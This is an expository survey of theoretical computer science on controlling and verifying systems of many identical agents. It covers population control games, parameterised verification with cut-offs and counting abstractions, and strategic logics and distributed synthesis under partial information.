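If we replace "every finite number" of agents with "infinitely many", we only need to record which states are occupied, because the opponent can send infinitely many agents along every possible route without running out. Bertrand and colleagues note that this version is PSPACE-complete, so it is probably easier than the finite problem.

A controller that can steer every finite group may still fail with an infinite one. In the splitting gadget, the controller can gather any finite group by halving it repeatedly, but an infinite group stays infinite after every halving, so some agents are always outside the target. A proof that the controller cannot steer an infinite group therefore does not show that it fails with any finite one.

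### The capacity game

Bertrand and colleagues keep the simpler record of occupied states but add a rule to stop the opponent from using infinitely many agents. They call the result the capacity game.

The rule involves accumulators. An accumulator is a set of states that agents can enter but never leave, though the set may change from step to step. The target f in the splitting gadget is an accumulator. If the opponent splits the agents in every round, at least one new agent enters f each time. With m agents this can happen at most m times, so the opponent needs infinitely many agents to keep splitting forever.

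The controller wins the capacity game if all the agents reach the target or if some accumulator has infinitely many entries, so it wins on the splitting gadget. Bertrand and colleagues proved that the controller wins the capacity game exactly when it can steer every finite group.

One direction of the proof is short. A play with m real agents never has an accumulator with infinitely many entries, so a strategy that wins the capacity game must win such a play by gathering the agents. The strategy depends only on which states are occupied and where agents have moved, not on how many there are, so it works for every m.

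The other direction is harder because the rule is slightly too permissive. It allows the opponent some plays that no finite group can produce. In these plays, every accumulator has finitely many entries, but no single bound on the number of entries holds for all accumulators.

The proof gets around this by using the fact that an opponent that can win the capacity game can do so with finite memory. Suppose that during a play the opponent's memory, the occupied states and the accumulator's states all return to their values at an earlier moment. If an agent had entered the accumulator in between, the controller could repeat that stretch of play forever. The accumulator would then have infinitely many entries, and the opponent would lose. A winning opponent therefore allows no more entries than there are combinations of these three values, which is at most its number of memory states times 4^|Q|.

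This bound lets the opponent use its strategy with a real group, if the group is large enough. Whenever the strategy sends agents from one state to several others, the opponent divides them evenly. The limit on entries restricts how many of these splits can use up the agents the opponent needs, so the opponent never runs out. The same calculation gives the doubly exponential upper bound on the threshold.

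To solve the capacity game, an algorithm has to detect whether some accumulator has infinitely many entries. A direct method takes doubly exponential time. Bertrand and colleagues showed that the algorithm needs to keep at most |Q|² records, each showing how agents have moved between states since some earlier step. With these records, the capacity game becomes a parity game with exponentially many positions, which an algorithm can solve in exponential time.

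They also proved that the population control problem is EXPTIME-hard, so it is EXPTIME-complete. In the hardness proof, each agent encodes one memory cell of a computer. Each command carries out one step of a computation, and a wrong command is fatal to some agent. The opponent's choices provide the alternation. Deciding whether k cops can win is also EXPTIME-complete, but the input to that problem includes the number of cops, while the input to the population control problem describes only a single agent.

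### How long gathering takes

Even if the controller can steer every finite group, it may need a long time to do so. Bertrand and colleagues give a six-state automaton in which the agents split between two states, and the controller can move on only when one of those two states is empty. Until then, it can move the agents in one state to a waiting place and let the rest split again.

The opponent's best reply is to put only one agent at a time in the state that leads to the waiting place. The last agent can go to the target only once all the others are waiting. The others then return to the start, and the process repeats. The number of steps grows in proportion to m², where m is the number of agents, so 100 agents need about 10,000 steps, compared with 14 in the splitting gadget.

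Nesting copies of this automaton slows the process further, because each copy adds four states and multiplies the number of steps by about m². With ten states, 100 agents need on the order of 100 million steps. Some automata with |Q| states need about m^((|Q|−2)/2) steps, whatever strategy the controller uses.

The strategy that Bertrand and colleagues' algorithm produces takes at most m^|Q| × 2^(|Q|⁴) steps. They call the strategy optimal because, on some automata, the number of steps that every strategy needs grows as m raised to a power proportional to |Q|. But there is still a large gap between the two bounds. The factor 2^(|Q|⁴) alone exceeds 10^3000 for an automaton with ten states, so the upper bound is of little use for estimating how long a real controller would take.

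### Agents that react at random

An opponent can have all the agents make the same unhelpful choice forever, but yeast cells do not coordinate against the experimenter in this way. Bertrand and colleagues point this out and suggest studying agents that react at random.

Colcombet and colleagues studied that version. Each agent now picks its reaction at random, independently of the others, and the controller must gather them all with probability 1. Changing the probabilities does not affect whether the controller can do this, as long as the same reactions remain possible.

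In one example, the controller can steer any number of agents that move at random, but it loses if an opponent chooses their moves. A first command moves agents at random between the start and an exit. A second command sends any agents at the exit into a left or right branch, again at random. Each branch then needs a different command, and the controller loses if it gives the wrong one. The controller repeats the first command until exactly one agent is at the exit, sends it into a branch, and then gives the command that branch needs. An opponent could prevent this by keeping all the agents at the start.

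The controller has to send the agents through one at a time, because two at the exit might end up in different branches. Waiting for exactly one agent to be at the exit can take extremely long. If each of 100 agents is equally likely to be at the start or the exit after each command, the chance that exactly one is at the exit is about one in 10^28. Colcombet and colleagues note that the expected wait grows exponentially with the number of agents. A strategy that succeeds with probability 1 may therefore still be too slow to gather the agents by a deadline.

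Colcombet and colleagues proved that an algorithm can decide whether the controller can steer every finite group of random agents. Their bound on its running time is non-elementary, so it grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. They also explain that the problem is undecidable for infinitely many random agents, although with an opponent the infinite version was easier than the finite one.

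*Controlling a Random Population is EXPTIME-hard* (Mascle, Shirmohammadi and Totzke, 2019) proves a complexity lower bound by making the controller guide each agent through a countdown game. In that game, one player picks numbers to subtract from a counter and tries to reach exactly zero, while the other steers the game around a graph. The game always ends after a limited number of turns, so random moves have some chance of matching a perfect opponent's. A controller that must succeed with probability 1 therefore needs a strategy that would also beat that opponent.

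Gimbert, Mascle and Totzke (2024), in *Optimally Controlling a Random Population*, found an exponential-time algorithm, so the problem with random agents is also EXPTIME-complete. They divide the agents into a large cohort, whose exact size does not matter, and a few individuals that the controller must track. The controller tries to send agents to the target along a "lucky" path, on which individuals stay apart from each other. If chance takes an agent off the path, the controller brings the stray individuals back to the cohort and tries again.

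They proved that if the controller can steer every finite group, it can do so while staying within a set of situations that has a short description. For each state, the description either limits the number of agents there to a value between 0 and |Q| or sets no limit. With five states, there are 7^5 = 16,807 such descriptions for each command. The algorithm starts with all of them.

1. Remove a description and command if some reaction to that command could lead outside the remaining set.
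2. Remove them if some group that fits the description has no path to the target inside the set.
3. Repeat until nothing changes. The controller can steer every finite group if the situation with any number of agents at the start is still in the set.

The second step is to decide whether arbitrarily many agents can get through when each command limits how many may move between certain states. Gimbert, Mascle and Totzke (2025), in *Optimal Sequential Flows*, showed how to do this in polynomial space, whereas the method of Colcombet and colleagues needed exponential space. In one example, a command lets only one agent cross from one waiting place to another, while any number may stay where they are. Sending it n times gets n agents across, so any number can eventually cross, although each fixed sequence of commands lets only a limited number through. The new method detects such cases by treating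 the limit as infinite whenever repeating a sequence lets more and more agents through.

The controller may also have to make random choices. Gimbert and colleagues give an example in which it must gather all the agents on one side of a symmetrical automaton by moving them across one at a time. Suppose the controller can count only up to some number K and always makes the same choice in situations that look the same to it. If both sides have more than K agents, it may move an agent one way, and the agents can return to the original arrangement in the next round, so no K is large enough for every group. A controller that chooses its moves at random eventually makes enough moves in the same direction to gather all the agents.

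The threshold can still be doubly exponential when agents react at random. Gimbert and colleagues showed this with the same kind of halving and clock as before, which still works because random agents have some chance of splitting evenly every time. They conjecture that the threshold is never larger than that, but nobody has proved it.

### When the extra agents help

*Explorable Parity Automata* (Hazard, Idir and Kuperberg, 2024) studies a similar game with the roles reversed. An opponent chooses a word one letter at a time, and after each letter the player moves several tokens through an automaton. If the automaton accepts the word, at least one token must follow an accepting route. The player does not know which letters are coming, so it uses the tokens to try several routes at once.

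An extra token never hurts the player, because it can move arbitrarily while the others follow the old strategy. But on one automaton with 3k + 1 states, the player needs 2^k tokens to be sure that one survives, because the opponent repeatedly picks the letter that eliminates the larger group. The same halving explains why the controller could steer seven agents but not eight.

Hazard and colleagues adapted a proof by Bertrand and colleagues to show that, for finite words, it is EXPTIME-complete to decide whether some finite number of tokens is enough. When some number is enough, the player may need doubly exponentially many. On other automata, no finite number is enough, because the opponent can eliminate the tokens one by one.

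## Can one proof cover every number of agents?

Suppose a server has room for 49 waiting requests and crashes when a fiftieth arrives. Tests with two, three and four clients succeed, and so would a complete proof for each of those sizes. To conclude anything about 50 clients from these results, an engineer needs a theorem that links small systems to large ones. Checking a size that seems large enough is not sufficient, because the threshold can be enormous, as it is in population control.

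Parameterised verification is the search for such theorems. The designer writes a template that describes one agent, and the system consists of n copies of it, sometimes with a controller or a few other templates. *Safety Analysis of Parameterized Networks with Shared Counters* (2026) describes the task as analysing the behaviour for every n, or finding an n at which a bug occurs. The main difficulty is that there are infinitely many systems to check.

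In many models an agent can stay idle without affecting the others, so any bad run with n agents is also possible with n + 1. A safety proof for 50 agents therefore covers every smaller number, but a proof for four doesn't establish safety for five.

### Why no algorithm works for every system

If n agents stand in a row, and each knows its neighbours and stores one cell of a computer's memory, together they can run any program that fits into n cells. If we define the "bug" as the program finishing, an algorithm can check for it at any fixed n, because n agents have finitely many configurations. But no algorithm can check for it at every n at once, because that would determine whether an arbitrary program ever finishes, which is impossible.

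In *Antichains for Concurrent Parameterized Games*, Bertrand, Bouyer and Staquet (2026) credit Apt and Kozen with the first undecidability result for parameterised systems. Verification can be undecidable even when the agents are very simple. In *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards*, Jaber, Jacobs and colleagues (2020) give the example of finite-state processes that pass a token with two possible values around a ring.

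The row of memory cells works only because each agent has its own place. Bertrand, Bouyer and Majumdar (2020) note that most verification problems become undecidable when agents have unique identifiers, especially if the agents' code can use those identifiers. Identical agents that cannot tell each other apart are much easier to verify. German and Sistla found verification algorithms for identical finite-state agents that interact in pairs.

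Checking a system for every number of agents can even be easier than checking it for one number. *Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks* (Horn and Sangnier, 2020) mentions a problem that is PSPACE-complete when the number of processes is known but in NP when the number can be anything. The algorithm can then add as many processes as it needs to build a run that violates the property.

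Identical agents do not guarantee decidability, however. Several other features can remove it:

- **Liveness goals.** If agents broadcast messages to all the others, safety is decidable, as Jaber and colleagues show, but liveness is not. Kouvaros and Lomuscio, in *Parameterised Model Checking for Alternating-time Temporal Logic*, use this fact to prove that their own problem is undecidable in general.
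- **Full information.** An agent that sees the whole configuration can count the others, which Kouvaros and Lomuscio say also leads to undecidability.
- **Clocks and data.** *Parameterized Reachability for Register Machines with Data* (2026) reports that reachability is decidable for processes with one clock each but not with two. For agents that store data from an infinite domain, it proves that one version of the problem is undecidable with just two global and two local registers.

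*Verification of Unbounded Client-Server Systems with Distinguishable Clients* (2026) allows clients to have identities but checks runs only up to a chosen number of steps. This also limits how many clients can take part, so the method would miss a failure that needs more clients.

### Cut-offs

A cut-off is a system size that settles all larger ones. In *Reactive Synthesis* (2018), a number c is a cut-off for a template and a specification if, for every n from c upwards, the system with n agents meets the specification exactly when the system with c agents does. The method has three steps:

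1. Prove that c is a cut-off for this kind of system and specification.
2. Check the system with c agents, using an ordinary model checker.
3. Check the smaller systems separately, if they matter.

For some algorithms that manage shared resources, the cut-off is the number of resources plus the number of processes the specification mentions, according to *Parameterized Model-Checking for Timed-Systems with Conjunctive Guards (Extended Version)* (2014). If there are three printers and the requirement is about any two clients, checking five clients is enough. Emerson and Namjoshi proved cut-offs for rings in which processes pass a token that carries no information, but the general problem becomes undecidable if the token can take two values.

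The engineer also needs to know the cut-off's value. *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems* (2013) points out that the problem can be undecidable even when cut-offs exist, because there may be no way to compute them.

If a cut-off c has been proven, a strategy that fails for any number of agents from c upwards also fails for c, so checking c agents will reveal the failure even if the strategy works for smaller numbers. But c may be far too large to check.

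### Counting the agents in each state

As in population control, a configuration of identical agents can be described by the number of agents in each state. Jaber and colleagues demonstrate this counting abstraction on a group of smoke detectors, at most two of which should report a fire.

Every detector starts in the state Env and moves to Ask if it senses smoke. A detector in Ask can broadcast an alarm, which sends all those in Ask to Pick and all those in Env to Idle. The group then chooses up to two detectors in Pick to move to Report, and the rest go to Idle. Finally, a reset returns everyone to Env. Here is one round with five detectors:

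| Event | Env | Ask | Idle | Pick | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two detectors sense smoke | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alarm | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Choice | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Reset | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

We can cover every number of detectors by working backwards from the bad configurations, as in Cops and Robbers. There are infinitely many of these configurations, but we only need to store the smallest ones.

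1. Start with the smallest bad list, which has three detectors in Report and none elsewhere.
2. Find the smallest lists from which one event leads to a stored list, or to a larger one.
3. Discard any new list that is at least as large, in every state, as one already stored.
4. Repeat until nothing new appears. The system is unsafe if some stored list has all its detectors in Env, and the smallest such list gives the smallest unsafe size.

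The procedure must stop, because every infinite sequence of such lists contains a list whose count for each state is at least as large as in some earlier list. It therefore detects a failure that appears only above some number of agents, and finds that number.

This reasoning requires that a larger group can always do what a smaller one can. The smoke detectors don't meet this requirement, because they can reset only if every detector is in Idle or Report. One extra detector in Pick blocks the reset, much as an extra cop can block a teammate. Jaber and colleagues call a condition like the one on the reset a guard, and they prove that safety is still decidable when guards meet certain restrictions.

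The guards are needed here because, without them, three detectors could all report. Suppose two sense smoke and one sounds the alarm, which puts two in Pick and one in Idle. An early reset returns the idle one to Env, and the other two move to Report. The third can then sense smoke, sound the alarm and join them.

### Searching with formulas

In *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, Felli, Gianola and Montali (2020) describe sets of configurations with formulas instead of using cut-offs or counting. They pass these formulas to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether formulas about numbers and data can be true.

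In the main example, robots attack a position that a cannon defends. Each robot must move to waypoint A or B and then to the target. Snow may block some of the paths, and nobody knows in advance which ones. The cannon can direct a pulse at one waypoint to stop robots from entering it, and can also fire at a waypoint where there are robots. The cannon and the robots take turns.

The defence can keep the pulse on A and fire at B whenever robots arrive there. This plan works against any number of attackers if each shot destroys every robot at B. If a shot is only guaranteed to destroy one robot, the plan works against a single attacker but can fail against two that move to B together.

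The method represents each variable, such as a robot's location, as an array with one cell per robot and no fixed length. The formula "there is a robot whose location is the target" then covers every number of robots. The search starts from this formula and repeatedly computes what must have been true one move earlier. For shots that may destroy only one robot, it runs roughly as follows:

| Moment | What must be true |
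|---|---|
| Bad configuration | A robot is at the target |
| Before the robots' last move | That robot was intact at B |
| Before the cannon's shot | A second robot was also at B, since the shot destroyed at least one |
| Before the robots' first move | Both robots were at the start, with the pulse on A |

The last line describes a possible opening of the game, so the defence is unsafe. The formulas mention two robots because the attack needs two to reach the target. The attackers need three to begin with, since the cannon always destroys at least one. If every shot instead destroys all the robots at B, no robot can be intact there after a shot. The search then runs out of new configurations, which proves that the plan is safe against any number of robots, regardless of the snow.

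Felli and colleagues model the two kinds of shot with two rules for shared events. Under the interleaved rule, a shot affects at least one of the agents it could affect. Under the concurrent rule, it affects all of them. For interleaved systems, every verdict is correct, and the search finds a failure if one exists for any number of agents. The search might never finish on a safe system, but it always finishes if no condition compares the variables of two different agents. For concurrent systems, a "safe" verdict is reliable, but an "unsafe" one may come from a run that cannot happen, so an engineer has to replay that run to check it.

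The tool took 2.7 seconds to find an attack in the interleaved version. But that test let the cannon act arbitrarily, and in the attack it never fires, so the result doesn't show whether the defence plan works. In another test, the tool took 6.7 seconds to prove that two trains can never be in a tunnel together, however many trains there are.

The running time depends on the number of templates, not the number of agents. The tool called the solver more than 800,000 times with three robot templates and 4 million times with four. The method also checks only rules that the designer has already written. Finding out whether any defence would work is a separate problem.

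### What a coalition can guarantee in a system of any size

Kouvaros and Lomuscio study that kind of problem with a version of ATL, a logic for describing what a coalition of agents can enforce. They build one abstract model that covers every number of agents. The model tracks each agent that the formula mentions, but for the others it records only which states are occupied.

This record can be too coarse. In one of their examples, an agent can take a resource only if another agent performs a certain action, and some of the others then move to a state they can never leave. Eventually nobody is left to help, so the number of times the agent can take the resource depends on the size of the group. The abstract model does not count the helpers, so it includes runs in which one is always available.

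Kouvaros and Lomuscio exclude such systems with two conditions on how agents take and release resources. For the remaining systems, they prove that the abstract model satisfies a formula exactly when every large enough real system does, so no failure above some size can go unnoticed. Their main example is again a tunnel, where the controller admits normal trains only if no priority train is waiting. They ask whether one priority train can keep all normal trains out, whatever the other trains do. Under their rules, it can, by renewing its request at every step and never entering.

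Lomuscio and Pirovano (2020), in *Parameterised Verification of Strategic Properties in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, add chance. Their formulas have the form

⟨⟨A⟩⟩ P≥r [ψ]

which means that the coalition A has a strategy that makes ψ true with probability at least r, whatever the other agents do. The coalition stays the same while the number of outsiders grows.

An extra outsider can never help the coalition, because the outsider is free to do nothing, so the coalition's best probability in the smallest system is an upper limit for all larger ones. For a lower limit, Lomuscio and Pirovano use an abstract model in which the outsiders can be in every state they could have reached, so they are at least as strong as any real group of outsiders.

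- If r is no higher than this lower limit, the formula is true at every size.
- If r is higher and ψ has a time limit, the formula fails at some size, because large enough systems come as close to the lower limit as we like.
- If r is higher and ψ has no time limit, the procedure checks larger and larger systems until one fails. It finds a failure if there is one, but may otherwise run forever.

They tested the method on a sender with four radio channels. A message gets through with probability 0.4 on a clear channel and 0.1 on a jammed one, and each attacker can jam one channel at a time. The sender has 15 steps to deliver three messages. If the sender picks channels at random and the attackers jam different ones, these figures give the following chances of success:

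| Agents, including the sender | Chance of delivering three messages |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97% |
| 2 | 91% |
| 3 | 76% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 or more | 18% |

A requirement of at least 40% therefore holds in every system of up to four agents and fails in every larger one. Lomuscio and Pirovano's tool also showed that the minimum is reached at five agents. It computed the limits for all sizes in about 5 seconds, but took about 450 seconds to check the five-agent system alone. However, the size of the abstract model can grow exponentially with the number of states in the template. In a longer version with five channels and 150 steps, the tool took about nine minutes for 25 messages and ran out of time at 50.

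The framework assumes that an idle agent has no effect on anyone. This excludes the crowding effect, because an extra teammate could always behave as if it were absent. The theorems therefore do not apply to the chase games with exclusive occupancy, where even an idle robot takes up a vertex.

*Logic-based Specification and Verification of Homogeneous Dynamic Multi-agent Systems* (2019) offers a notation that makes crowding easy to state. Its formula ⟨⟨C, N⟩⟩ χ means that C controllable agents can guarantee χ against N uncontrollable ones, and either number can be a variable. If χ is the condition that no robber is ever caught, then on the ring of four vertices ⟨⟨1, 1⟩⟩ χ is true and ⟨⟨2, 1⟩⟩ χ is false.

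### When the agents do not know how many they are

A team may have a winning strategy for each possible size and still be unable to win if its members do not know how many they are. Bertrand, Bouyer and Majumdar study this problem for safety goals. An opponent secretly picks the number of agents, k, and agents 1 to k then play together. They cannot communicate, but they all see which vertices the game visits. Each agent needs one strategy that is safe whatever k is.

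In one example, the first move leads to one vertex if the number of agents, k, is even and to another if k is odd. At a later vertex, an even team must all play a, while an odd team can stay safe by all playing b. The agents can win by remembering which vertex the first move led to. If the game started at the later vertex, no strategy would be safe for both even and odd teams.

Bertrand, Bouyer and Majumdar proved that an algorithm can decide in exponential space whether such a strategy exists, and that the problem is PSPACE-hard. The algorithm unfolds the arena into a tree and stops each branch when a vertex repeats, because the agents can then safely repeat their earlier choice. Any strategy it accepts is safe for every number of agents, k. The strategy may need exponential memory. In one family of arenas, the agents can tell from their route whether k is a multiple of 2, of 3, of 5 and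 so on through the primes, so ten such tests distinguish 1,024 kinds of team.

Bertrand, Bouyer and Staquet consider a single player, Eve, who must reach a target against an unknown number of opponents. Deciding whether she can is PSPACE-complete. The standard method adds to each vertex the set of opponent counts that are still possible. If one opponent would have led to vertex x and several to vertex y, then Eve knows when she reaches y that she has at least two opponents.

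A strategy that wins for a set of possible numbers of agents also wins for any subset of it. The 2026 algorithms therefore store, for each vertex, only the largest sets with which Eve can win from there. They solved games with thousands of combinations of vertex and set in under five minutes. An older search was faster on many games that Eve wins, but it timed out much earlier on games built from logical formulas.

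### Building one program for every value

Maderbacher and Bloem (2025), in *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis*, construct programs instead of checking them. Their parameters are whole numbers that describe the environment, such as the ends of a track, and not numbers of agents. Their tool, Prasanva, works in a loop:

1. Synthesize a separate program for each of a few parameter values.
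2. Generalize these into one program that contains the parameters.
3. Propose a proof, made up of an invariant and a quantity that measures progress towards the goal.
4. Check the proof for all values. If it fails for some value, add that value to the first step and repeat.

One example is a robot that must keep visiting both ends of a track that runs from min to max, while wind pushes it around. The tool first solved the tracks from 0 to 2 and from 1 to 3. When the robot heads for the left end, it should step left only if the wind leaves it at min + 1 or further right. On both tracks min + 1 equals max − 1, and the tool used max − 1 in its general rule, which is wrong for longer tracks. The proof then failed for the track from −4 to 0. After solving that case, the tool found the correct rule and proved it for all tracks.

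Prasanva solved 29 of 31 benchmarks within the five-minute limit, using at most five separate programs for each. Of the two tools it was compared with, Sweap solved two benchmarks and Issy solved none, although Issy showed that one more specification was realizable. The general problem is undecidable even if every individual case is decidable, so the loop may never end. If it ends with a proof, the program cannot fail above some parameter value. That guarantee does not extend to extra agents, for which Maderbacher and Bloem point to earlier work by Jacobs and Bloem that synthesizes a system at the cut-off size.

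## What changes when agents see only part of the system?

Agents have partial information when they must choose moves without seeing the whole configuration. They may not know the size of their own team, but more often the missing facts are behind a wall or inside another machine, and each agent misses different ones. In Cops and Robbers, every cop sees everything, so we can treat the team as a single player who moves all the cops. We can't do this when teammates have separate views, because no agent has all the information that the team's moves might depend on.

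For example, suppose two agents each see a signal, 0 or 1, that the other cannot see. Each must immediately output the other's signal, without communicating. A controller that saw both signals could swap them, but the agents have no winning strategy. Agent 1's output can depend only on its own signal, so whatever rule it follows, the opponent can give agent 2 the opposite of that output.

The controller's plan is unusable here because it requires agent 1 to output 0 in one situation and 1 in another that looks the same to it. Agents with separate views can carry out only uniform strategies, in which each agent always makes the same move in situations it cannot tell apart.

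The opponent has no winning strategy either. If it always sends 1 to agent 1 and 0 to agent 2, it loses to a pair of agents that always output 0 and 1. In Cops and Robbers, by contrast, one side can always force a win.

Agreeing on a plan beforehand still helps if only one agent has to be right. Agent 1 outputs its own signal, and agent 2 outputs the opposite of its own. Agent 1 is right if the signals are equal, and agent 2 is right if they differ.

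### What an agent knows

The knowledge operator K expresses what an agent can work out from its view. The formula K₁ φ, "agent 1 knows φ", is true in a state if φ is true in every state that agent 1 cannot tell apart from that one. If agent 1's signal is 1 and the other signal is 0, agent 1 knows that its own signal is 1 but does not know that the other is 0, because its view would be the same if the other were 1.

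*The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) also uses an operator D for distributed knowledge, which is what a group would know if its members pooled their views. The two agents have distributed knowledge of both signals. A central controller could use all of this knowledge, but each agent can use only what it knows itself.

Knowledge can also be part of the goal. In *Towards Partial Order Reductions for Strategic Ability* (Jamroga, Penczek and colleagues, 2020), for example, Alice and Bob must exchange a secret without Cathy ever learning it.

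Partial information also gives "the team can win" two meanings. Suppose the opponent has already set the signals to 1 and 0. The strategy "agent 1 outputs 0, agent 2 outputs 1" is uniform and succeeds from this state, so the team has what logicians call objective ability. Each agent knows that such a strategy exists, since there is one for every pair of signals, but does not know which one to use. Subjective ability requires a single strategy that succeeds from every state that some member of the team considers possible, and no such strategy exists here. An engineer who wants the agents to succeed without outside help needs the team to have subjective ability.

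### One agent with a partial view

With only one agent, partial information makes the problem larger but still solvable. The standard method replaces each configuration with the set of configurations the agent considers possible, then solves the new game as if the agent had full information. Alur, Moarref and Topcu call this new game the knowledge game in *Compositional Synthesis of Reactive Controllers for Multi-Agent Systems*. It can be exponentially larger than the original game. For example, 100 configurations have more than 10^30 subsets.

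*Limited Visibility Cops and Robber* (Clarke, Cox and colleagues, 2017) studies cops who can see the robber only within a fixed distance. Suppose a cop is on vertex 0 of a ring of five vertices, numbered 0 to 4, and can see one step in each direction. If she doesn't see the robber, he must be on 2 or 3. She then steps to 1, which brings vertex 2 into view. If she still doesn't see him, he must be on 3, so she knows where he is without having seen him.

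If she had come to vertex 1 from vertex 2 instead, she would conclude by the same reasoning that the robber is on vertex 4. She sees the same thing from vertex 1 in both cases, so she has to remember where she came from. With full information, the winner of such a chase never needs to remember earlier moves.

The knowledge game also works for a team whose members instantly share everything they see, because they then have only one view between them.

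### Why separate views can defeat every algorithm

In distributed synthesis, we are given several processes, the channels that connect them, and a specification. The task is to find a program for each process so that together the programs meet the specification for every possible input. Pnueli and Rosner proved this problem undecidable in *Distributed reactive systems are hard to synthesize* (1990). Finkbeiner notes that it is undecidable even with only two independent processes. The basic undecidability result follows from Peterson and Reif's earlier proof that multi-player games of incomplete information are undecidable.

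The usual proof makes two agents print the run of a computer program as a series of snapshots of the computer's memory. Each agent has a private start signal, and the opponent decides when to send it. The specification has four rules:

1. After its signal, each agent prints snapshots one symbol at a time, beginning with the computer's initial state.
2. If both signals come at the same moment, the agents must print the same symbols.
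3. If agent 2's signal comes just as agent 1 begins its second snapshot, agent 1's snapshots must from then on be exactly one computing step ahead of agent 2's.
4. Each agent must eventually print a snapshot in which the program has finished.

An LTL formula can express these rules because it only has to compare symbols that the agents print at about the same time, and one computing step changes only a few neighbouring symbols.

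The rules force both agents to print the true run. Suppose agent 2 starts one snapshot late. It prints the initial state while agent 1 prints its second snapshot, which must therefore be the correct next state. Agent 1 cannot see when agent 2 started, so it must print this second snapshot in every case. Agent 2 might have started at the same time as agent 1, so agent 2's second snapshot must match agent 1's. The same argument applies to each later snapshot.

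The agents can therefore satisfy the fourth rule exactly when the program finishes. If an algorithm for distributed synthesis existed, we could use it to decide whether any given program finishes, which is impossible. A controller that saw both signals could satisfy the rule without running the program, because it could detect which comparison applied and have the agents print a made-up snapshot of a program about to finish.

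### Which teams remain decidable

Finkbeiner and Schewe's *Uniform Distributed Synthesis* shows that an arrangement of processes and channels is decidable exactly when it has no information fork. An information fork occurs when two processes each receive information from the environment that the other cannot fully deduce.

The two agents with private signals form a fork. If agent 2 could also see agent 1's signal, there would be no fork, and an algorithm could determine, for every specification, whether the pair can meet it. It would still determine that they cannot match each other's signals, because agent 1 still could not see agent 2's signal.

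Pipelines have no fork, because the environment sends information only to the first process and each process passes its output to the next. Every process can therefore work out anything that the later ones learn.

Adding a process can create a fork, which can leave no general method for finding out whether a strategy exists. In a ring where neighbours communicate in both directions and one process is connected to the environment, this problem is decidable with four processes but not with five. The ring of four has one process furthest from the connection, and it gets information from both sides. The ring of five has two, and each gets its information from a different side. Fixing the program of one of these two in advance makes the problem decidable. This effect differs from crowding, in which extra agents remove a team's winning strategy.

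When there is no fork, Finkbeiner and Schewe's algorithm ranks the processes by how much information they have. A better-informed process can predict what a less-informed one will do, so the algorithm can handle them one at a time, starting with the best informed. Checking for a fork is fast, taking time proportional to at most n² × v for n processes and v variables.

Synthesis itself can take far longer. *Asynchronous Games over Tree Architectures* (Genest, Gimbert and colleagues, 2012) studies processes that run at their own pace and exchange everything they know about the past whenever they act together. The paper proves that synthesis is decidable if the communication links form a tree, but each extra level of the tree adds another exponential to the running time.

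### ATL under partial information

Under partial information, an ATL formula such as ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F Goal is true only if coalition A has a uniform strategy that guarantees reaching the goal.

The usual backward algorithm no longer works. It chooses a move for each configuration separately, so it may choose different moves in two configurations that look the same to an agent. An algorithm for uniform strategies has to consider all such configurations together.

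The difficulty of verification depends on whether the agents have memory. A memoryless agent chooses its move from its current view alone, so it has finitely many strategies. If two agents each have ten possible views and four actions, they have 4^20, or about 10^12, joint strategies. According to Jamroga and colleagues, checking a formula with one coalition and one temporal operator is NP-complete. An algorithm can guess a joint strategy and quickly check that it works. For ATL as a whole, the problem is Δ₂ᴾ-complete, meaning it takes polynomial time if guessing and checking a strategy counts as one step. With full information, it takes polynomial time without guessing.

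If agents remember everything they have seen, they have infinitely many strategies. Depending on the set-up, model checking then ranges from EXPTIME-complete to undecidable.

### Systems with short descriptions

These results assume that the input lists every state. He et al. (October 2026) analyzed the case where a short set of Boolean formulas describes the system instead, as in the input languages of many practical tools. The agents are memoryless and must use uniform strategies.

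| Formulas | All states listed | Short description |
|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, objective ability | P | PSPACE |
| One step ahead, subjective ability | Between NP and Δ₂ᴾ | P^NEXP |
| ATL, either kind of ability | Δ₂ᴾ | P^NEXP |
| ATL\*, either kind of ability | PSPACE | P^NEXP |
| Strategy logic with knowledge operators | PSPACE | AEXP(poly) |

NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. P^NEXP is the class of problems an algorithm can solve in polynomial time if it can get the answer to any NEXP problem in one step. AEXP(poly) allows exponential time and a polynomial number of switches between "there is a choice" and "for every choice". With full information, checking ATL formulas on short descriptions of systems is complete for ordinary exponential time.

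The problem takes more computation because a system with a short description can require an enormous strategy. An agent that sees 30 yes-or-no variables has more than a billion possible views, and its strategy must give a move for each one. He and colleagues use this in their hardness proofs by having each agent represent an unknown Boolean function, with the agent's view as the input and its move as the output. Deciding whether a uniform strategy exists then means deciding whether some set of functions makes a given formula true for all inputs.

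The first two rows differ because objective ability only requires a strategy to work from the current state, and an agent can extend any legal first move to a uniform strategy. For subjective ability, the same strategy must also work from every state that looks the same to the agent, and there can be exponentially many of these.

Huang, Chen and Su had classified ATL and ATL\* on short descriptions as NEXP-complete, but He and colleagues found mistakes in both halves of the proof. The hardness argument used a formula about only the next step, for which the problem is only PSPACE-complete. The upper-bound argument established membership in AEXP(poly), not NEXP.

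### Skipping equivalent orders of events

One practical response is to make the model smaller before checking it. If two trains move independently on separate tracks, the result is the same whichever moves first. A model that includes every possible order therefore contains many duplicates. Partial order reduction explores only enough of the orders to represent the rest.

Jamroga and colleagues allow the reduction to ignore the order of two events if they involve different agents and at least one is invisible. An invisible event involves no member of the coalition and changes nothing that the formula mentions. They proved that a reduction designed for LTL also preserves ATL\* formulas for memoryless agents that see only their own local states. The formulas cannot use the "next" operator or put one coalition's abilities inside another's. Because the reduction is the same as for LTL, they could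 use the existing model checker SPIN.

They tested it on three systems:

- **Trains sharing a tunnel:** the full model grows exponentially with the number of trains, and has 6,144 reachable states for ten trains. The reduced model grows only in proportion to the number of trains.
- **A pipeline of processes:** the reduction removed more than 90% of the model in the larger cases.
- **An election with seven voters and one coercer:** it removed 62% of the states and up to 70% of the transitions. The formula was that a voter can vote for one candidate while showing the coercer a receipt for another.

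These tests measured the size of the models, not the time needed to check them. Researchers later found flaws in the definition of ability that Jamroga and colleagues used, but fixed them without losing the reduction.

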